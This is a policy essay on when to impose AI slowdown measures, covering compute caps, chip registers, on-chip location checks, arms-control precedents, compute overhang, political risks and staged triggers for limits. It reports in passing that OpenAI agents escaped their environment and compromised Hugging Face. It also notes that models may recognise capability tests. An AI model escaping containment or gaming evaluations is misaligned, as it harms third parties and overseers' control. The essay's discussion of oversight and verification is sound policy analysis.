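**National caps.** The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could impose a national cap today with essentially no preparation. The simplest version would make companies use all their compute to serve customers until better rules were ready. The four months in the table come from a California bill, SB 27, which Senator Josh Becker introduced on 8 December 2026. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the bill would cap the share of compute that the largest developers use for frontier AI research and restrict their use of new models for that research. Both rules would take effect on 1 April 2027 and apply to companies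 that spent more than $1 billion on such research in the previous year and have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors. The legislature has not yet passed it, and companies would need working records of their compute by April.

**Chip registration.** The two lead times are legal deadlines. The draft treaty gives countries 120 days to list their chips, and the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year to impose location checks. Neither deadline shows how fast anyone can do the work. Finding chips that their owners hide would take longer.

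**International training limits.** Scher and Thiergart estimated that it would take less than a year to prepare inspectors to count chips, or to slow the connections between them. The table adds up to a year for setting this up at every large site. The AI Futures Project thinks that if a dangerous system were close and nobody had prepared, countries might have to shut down most of their AI chips for a while. They could do this in an emergency, but it would be very costly, and all the countries involved would have to accept the cost at the same time.

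**Research limits.** The estimate of one to three years is a guess at how long it would take to write the rules, set up an agency and find the people who do the relevant work. Rules for a few large companies could come sooner. The start date matters more for research limits than for most controls, because a government cannot recall a method once researchers have published it.

**Security of weights.** The AI Futures Project says that American companies are far from able to protect their models against states. The assumed two to four years is the time needed to reach that level of protection, and basic defences against criminals should take less. Security has to be in place before a dangerous model exists, so a slowdown could help by giving companies time to improve it.

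**On-chip mechanisms.** Scher and Thiergart estimated that secure location checks would take two to four years to develop and secure processors two to five. New chips then have to replace or outnumber the old ones. If computing power keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, chips with the new mechanism would provide about 62% of total computing power after one year of sales and 85% after two, so the table adds two years to the development time. Barnett wants chips that stop working without proof of their location, because an owner could switch off a weaker mechanism. Simple location checks could be ready much sooner, but a capable state could probably defeat them.

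If the early date is right, only a national cap and perhaps a chip register can still start in time without relying on the shortest estimates of how long the work takes. The controls that would make an international agreement trustworthy are already late. Even if the later date is right, work on secure chips would have to begin almost immediately and take no longer than Scher and Thiergart's shortest estimate.

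Some governments may prefer to wait until AI reaches an agreed milestone. The AI Futures Project is confident that strict limits would be good once an automated coder is close, but when its members wrote the proposal, they disagreed about whether to impose the limits immediately. They saw two problems with waiting. A government might change its mind, or AI might pass a more dangerous milestone before everyone agreed that it had reached the first.

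A national cap that takes four months to introduce can wait for a milestone, but work on a chip that takes four years should start earlier. For the quicker controls, the AI Futures Project recommends starting trials now, such as requiring companies to use 5–20% of their compute for safety research and publish the results. Companies and auditors could then find faults in the rules before anyone needed to enforce a strict version at short notice.

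## Can a control begin too early?

A government that acts early on a new technology has to act on less information. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes him: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." By the time people know what harm the technology does, companies and customers depend on it and resist change.

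*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, reviews forty years of experience and finds that governments often escape the dilemma. They did well with new technologies that caused harm in familiar ways, such as by releasing known pollutants, and with dangerous systems run by a few competent organisations, such as nuclear power plants. They did worse with vague, wide-ranging capabilities and with harms that depend on how people respond to an invention. Frontier AI training, like nuclear power, happens at a few sites, but in most other respects AI looks like one of the hard cases.

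The article adds that regulators can safely act late only if the harm can be reversed. Governments let millions of polluting cars onto the roads before making manufacturers cut their emissions, and the air recovered, but nobody can retrieve every copy of a published model.

With AI, the two halves of the dilemma also occur at the same time. The industry is already hard to restrain. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion, days before it called on leading laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause. Yet experts still disagree about how dangerous the next models will be.

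### Timing and verification in arms control

In June 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed putting all dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. Inspectors would have had wide access, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The United States would have given up its bombs once the system worked. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and objected to the inspections and the loss of its veto. It tested its own bomb in 1949. The United States proposed the plan about as early as it could have, but the two sides could not agree on who should give up an advantage first.

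The Non-Proliferation Treaty came much later, in 1968, after five states had tested nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy had warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today. Inspectors check that members without nuclear weapons do not divert uranium or plutonium to make them. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, but the treaty still seems to have achieved a lot despite coming late.

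The 1963 treaty on nuclear tests shows how much verification can matter. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, all of which they could detect from abroad. They could not agree on how many inspections a ban on underground tests would need, so they left those tests legal.

In 1995, countries banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had deployed them widely. The ban has no inspection system, and countries have mostly respected it. But armies gave up very little, because they could keep the lasers they use to measure distances and guide bombs. An earlier ban on dropping explosives from balloons did not last once aircraft became useful.

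| Agreement | Timing | Could others check compliance? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing from balloons, 1899 | Before military aeroplanes | Yes, since bombing is visible | France, Germany and Russia did not renew it in 1907 |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | One state had the bomb | Only with very intrusive inspections | Never adopted |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | After hundreds of tests | Yes, from abroad | The three original members moved their tests underground |
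| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Five states had the bomb | Mostly, through inspections | Nine states have the bomb |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | After several countries had developed them | Hardly | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | After decades of use | Mostly, through inspections | Members destroyed their declared stocks by 2023, but Syria cheated |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Before wide deployment | Hardly | Mostly respected |

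In these cases, verification explains more about whether a control held than early timing, which explains little. The laser ban held without verification because so little was at stake. Seven agreements are too few to prove anything, and countries tend to sign the treaties they already expect to keep.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why verification so often fails. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a country is keeping its promises, but not so much that an enemy could use the information to attack it. Often no level of monitoring does both. They found this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, in the arms races between the world wars and in the Cold War.

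In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply the idea to technologies with both military and civilian uses. If outsiders cannot easily tell the uses apart, inspectors have to look closely. If the technology is also used throughout a country's armed forces and economy, close inspection exposes too many other secrets. Agreements are least likely where both conditions hold.

AI is close to that worst case. The same chips can train a model or answer customers' questions, and one data centre can serve both hospitals and an army. As armed forces use more AI, inspections will probably reveal more military secrets, which is a good reason to set up inspections while most chips still do commercial work. Scher and colleagues also expect delay to make verification harder because chips will spread, more suppliers may learn to make them, and AI may speed up its own development.

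In his essay for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Muhammad Amir thinks that because verification is difficult, governments should give up on stopping AI and control its most dangerous uses instead. That would avoid many of the drawbacks of a pause. But a dangerous use may need only one server, so it can be harder to detect than the training that made it possible.

### Limits set in ignorance

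If nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, a threshold set early will probably be wrong. The United States chose 10^26 FLOP for its reporting rule in 2023, and three years later Anthropic could advance the frontier with less training compute than that.

Scher and colleagues respond by choosing a low limit, because they think a limit set too high could lead to catastrophe, while one set too low mainly means lost money and fewer useful products. Their limit of 10^24 FLOP would ban new training runs as large as those for DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24), two models that people have used without any catastrophe.

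A low limit on compute is reasonable for someone who thinks the next models might be catastrophic, but it will look arbitrary to everyone else. Not knowing how much compute is dangerous is a much weaker objection to registers and reporting duties. Governments would learn from them how much compute developers use for models of different abilities, and they need this information to set a better limit.

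### Chips and ideas that accumulate

Lifland warned that better methods could pile up unused during a pause and cause a sudden jump afterwards. Stockpiled chips could have the same effect. Suppose a two-year pause holds the largest training run at a fixed size. The table assumes that the world's computing power grows 2.6-fold a year and that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 10 a year.

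| What continues during the pause | Possible increase in effective training compute at the end |
|---|---|
| Neither chip production nor research | None |
| Chip production only | 7-fold |
| Research only | 9- to 100-fold |
| Both | 60- to 680-fold |

The models that followed a pause would be no more capable than if nobody had paused, because the same growth would have happened anyway. The objection is that people would have less time to notice problems and adapt at each step. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists a version of this argument among the common objections to slowing down: faster capabilities work may make progress smoother, and smoothness may matter more than extra time. Safety researchers would also have to spend the pause testing their ideas on older models.

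An authority could avoid the jump by raising the limit gradually. If it allowed a threefold increase every six months, a 60-fold increase would take about two years and a 680-fold increase about three. The authority could also restrict chip production and research during the pause, so that a smaller increase accumulates.

*Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, which defends pausing, also argues that any jump from unused chips would be small compared with the acceleration from AI systems taking over AI research. That may be true, but automated researchers could also use the spare chips. Accumulated chips are therefore a serious problem for a pause that limits only the size of training runs. Gradual release works only if the agreement survives.

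### Spending political support too soon

In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter asking developers to pause for six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. Developers did not pause. If governments had imposed a pause, it would have ended long before today's models existed, and the public might have been less willing to accept another.

In *Press Play To Continue*, Anton Leicht calls pausing "bad policy and worse politics". He wrote the essay in March 2026, after Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop the construction of data centres. Leicht expects pauses to appeal to the more radical wings of both parties but not to the centre. If one did pass, he thinks it would probably apply only to the United States and omit important safety measures, such as limits on the models companies use internally. He prefers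 to start with transparency rules, then add outside audits, and then narrowly targeted measures for any remaining dangers.

Some supporters of a treaty share his concern. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* warns that the bill would not slow China and could set back the movement for a verified international ban on superintelligence.

*Contra Leicht on AI pauses* replies that the political climate is changing quickly and that an anti-AI movement will exist whether or not safety advocates join it. It also asks what supporters of smaller steps would do if audits convinced them that only a global pause could work. Leicht answers that safety advocates could be strong enough to make a pause popular but too weak to control its design. *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, from Sanders's Senate office, says the bill does ban exporting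 AI chips to countries without similar protections, including China. But Leicht thinks verifiable export controls would take a long time to set up, and that people who simply dislike AI would not insist on them.

This bill's main fault is what it restricts, not when it takes effect. A ban on new data centres would still let companies train dangerous models in the ones they have. A cap on training or research would address the danger more directly, without requiring a permanent halt to construction.

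Waiting brought more support in 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed the petition to pace automated AI research, along with company leaders. In September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

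Visible danger can persuade people whom earlier warnings did not, but a government that waits for an incident is relying on the first one being small.

### Rivals who respond

Early limits can also push rivals to stop depending on the suppliers that make enforcement possible. US export controls have already given Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Leicht worries that a pause would cause a similar change in research. In his reply to *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, he says motivated groups would look for other ways to build advanced AI, perhaps ones designed to avoid monitoring. Those methods would probably depend less on the international chip supply chain, so the next attempt to control AI would be harder to enforce.

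This is a good argument against a long pause that doesn't restrict research or chip production. It is weaker against a short one, because chip factories take years to build and nobody knows how to train a powerful general model on a few machines. Developers also have commercial reasons to look for cheaper methods even without a pause.

Whether rivals race depends partly on what they expect others to do. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) gives an example with two countries. The chance of human extinction is 50% if one country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both hold back. A country that expects its rival to rush then has reason to rush too. But if the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and building superintelligence first may not be worth that risk.

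In this example, a country that assumes its rival will cheat can cause the race it fears. An early offer to negotiate might prevent that. Carlsmith acknowledges that the example fails if one government doesn't believe in the danger, because that government will rush no matter what the other does. Early talks are therefore more useful than an early unilateral halt. Scher and colleagues think such a halt might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

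### What a delay costs

Slowing AI also delays its benefits. If safe superintelligence could cure most diseases, many people who could have lived much longer would die during a pause. Nick Bostrom argued in 2026 that, for people alive today, even a perfectly run slowdown should last a few years at most. In his argument, how quickly the risk falls matters more than how high it is at the start.

A simple formula shows the trade-off. Let p be the chance that superintelligence causes a catastrophe if developers build it now, and d the amount by which a year's delay reduces that chance. Let m be the chance of dying from something else during the year. If the only goal is to reach a safe superintelligence alive, the delay is worthwhile when

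d > m(1 − p) ÷ (1 − m).

Carlsmith uses 0.75% for m, based on about 60 million deaths a year among 8 billion people. Bostrom uses 2.5%, based on an average of 40 years left to live. For humanity as a whole, Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1%. The table shows how much a year of delay must reduce the risk from AI.

| Yearly risk from other causes | If AI risk starts at 10% | If AI risk starts at 50% |
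|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (humanity, Carlsmith) | 0.09 points | 0.05 points |
| 0.75% (individuals, Carlsmith) | 0.7 points | 0.4 points |
| 2.5% (individuals, Bostrom) | 2.3 points | 1.3 points |

Carlsmith thinks the first years of a slowdown could easily achieve reductions of this size, because researchers would begin with the easiest safety improvements. He therefore favours several years of restraint if the world could start and stop it sensibly. Later years would probably help less, so the case for a pause of decades is much weaker on these numbers.

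The result depends heavily on what people do during the pause. If safety research stops along with everything else, d could be close to zero. A pause would do more harm if other dangers grew while it lasted, for example because existing AI models made biological attacks easier. It would do less harm if the limits still allowed specialised systems that help doctors and scientists, as Scher and colleagues propose.

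### Powers that are hard to end

A temporary limit can also become permanent. In 2023, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who wrote *The Closing Window*) guessed there was a 10–50% chance of restrictions with no fixed end date that would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. He pointed to Germany, which suspended some of its nuclear power for three months in 2011 and later abandoned nuclear power altogether. An AI pause could easily become permanent too if developers had to prove their systems were safe before resuming, since nobody knows how to do that.

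The data centre bill gives some support to this worry. It would stay in force until new laws dealt with climate damage, electricity prices, job losses and the sharing of AI companies' wealth. Congress might not settle all those questions for decades.

Matthew Barnett, who opposed an indefinite pause but was uncertain about a short one, also argued that a very long pause would need something close to a global police state. As training gets cheaper, more people could break the rules, so governments would have to watch more people. This reasoning is sound for a ban lasting many decades. But most states would probably abandon a pause before accepting that much surveillance, so the pause is more likely to fail than to create a world government.

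Carlsmith worries most that international limits will concentrate power. A national regulator can approve a technology without owning it, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does with aircraft. The United States and China have no equally neutral body to regulate them both. They might form one shared AI project, or one country might impose the rules through military superiority. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight between independent bodies, requiring transparency and adding sunset clauses, which end a power on a set date unless governments renew it.

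A sunset clause is useful, but a control that has one may still be extended. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally had a term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. A fixed end date also lets rivals plan to have their chips and methods ready by then. Reviewing the control every year or two, and publishing the reasons for continuing it, would make it harder for companies and states to plan for its end.

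### Preparing now and limiting later

Most of these objections apply to strict limits and much less to preparation. A government can count chips and train inspectors without stopping anyone's work. Carlsmith calls this "building the brakes". Collingridge himself gave similar advice, recommending decisions that would be easy to correct if they proved wrong.

The July 2026 petition also asks for preparation. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI talks with China to write guidelines for rapid gains in ability and prepare ways to verify them. The institute also wants Congress to make sure companies can build data centres in America. On this view, preparing to slow down is compatible with trying to stay ahead.

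The petition's supporters speak of "pacing" AI rather than pausing it. Fist and Khan point out in *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* that policymakers first have to know what "pacing" means. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth's comparison with a car, in which pausing means braking and pacing means not attaching a giant rocket engine. By that definition, ordinary progress could continue, and governments would step in only if automated research made it much faster.

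Scher and colleagues ultimately aim for a complete halt, but they also describe a staged version of their treaty that builds up to the full agreement. The table shows one possible sequence, using measures from earlier sections.

| Stage | Measures | Cost if the danger proves small |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Chip register, audited compute records, incident reports, trained inspectors | Paperwork and some lost secrecy |
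| After an early warning | Cap on research compute, approval for large training runs | Slower progress and higher prices |
| After a serious warning | Ban on larger runs, and switching off chips that nobody can check | Very large economic losses |

Efforts to protect the ozone layer followed a similar path. In 1985, countries agreed to cooperate on research. Two years later, they agreed to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the 1990s. As the evidence grew and substitutes improved, they decided in 1990 to end production by 2000, and in 1992 wealthy countries moved that date to 1996. Few companies made the chemicals, just as few make AI chips now. But the damage built up slowly enough for negotiators to correct a weak first agreement, and there may be less time to do that with AI.

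The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could impose a cap today, but says that preparation "could make the pacing more effective and less costly". One reader objected that no law allows such a cap. The June 2026 order against Anthropic shows that the government has some power over particular models. A general cap on research would probably need a new law, and drafting one is a way to prepare that takes few resources.

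Preparation also has risks. A complete register of chips would help thieves and foreign saboteurs choose targets. A government that can see and switch off every large cluster could use that power against a political opponent or seize the strongest models. Officials could reduce these risks by keeping the register separate from the power to act on it, and by recording only the number, type and location of chips until a later stage requires more.

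International approval is harder to run safely. Before allowing a more powerful model, inspectors would need to study how the developer built it and why it should be safe. Carlsmith warns that inspectors secretly working for a rival state could pass the methods to that state's hidden projects, which would speed up the research that approval was supposed to control. Governments could begin by sharing safety tests and incident reports, which usually reveal less about training methods.

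### Whether a trigger can come in time

A staged plan works only if governments recognise the moment to move to the next stage. They could agree on several kinds of trigger.

| Trigger | When governments would know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Planned training compute | Before training | Says little about ability |
| Test of a model's abilities | During or after training | Models may recognise the test, and experts may dispute the result |
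| Speed of AI research | Months later | Hard to measure, and companies hold most of the data |
| Serious incident | Immediately, if someone reports it | The first incident may be the catastrophe |
| Fixed date | Years ahead | Has no connection to the danger |

Delays can easily use up the time a warning provides. Suppose a test shows a worrying ability a year before developers could build a dangerous model. Officials take two months to confirm the result, governments argue for another three, and a cap takes four more to introduce. The cap then begins three months before the model could be built. But if AI doubles the speed of research right after the test, the model could be ready in six months, three months before the cap begins.

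Companies could make the delay longer. A developer near a trigger has reason to finish its current project quickly or dispute the measurement. Measurements of research speed are already uncertain enough to dispute, as METR's wide range of estimates for Anthropic's recent speedup shows.

Negotiators could save time by having a limit begin automatically after a particular test result, or on a set date, unless both the United States and China agreed to postpone it. Developers would then have a reason to provide evidence of safety quickly. But either government could block a postponement, even if its real aim was to hold back the other's companies.

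No single measurement seems reliable enough to trigger a strict international ban. A better rule would let any one of several early warnings start a mild limit, such as a three-month cap on research compute, and require stronger evidence to extend or tighten it. False alarms would then do fairly little harm, and officials would have time to investigate while the most dangerous work slowed.
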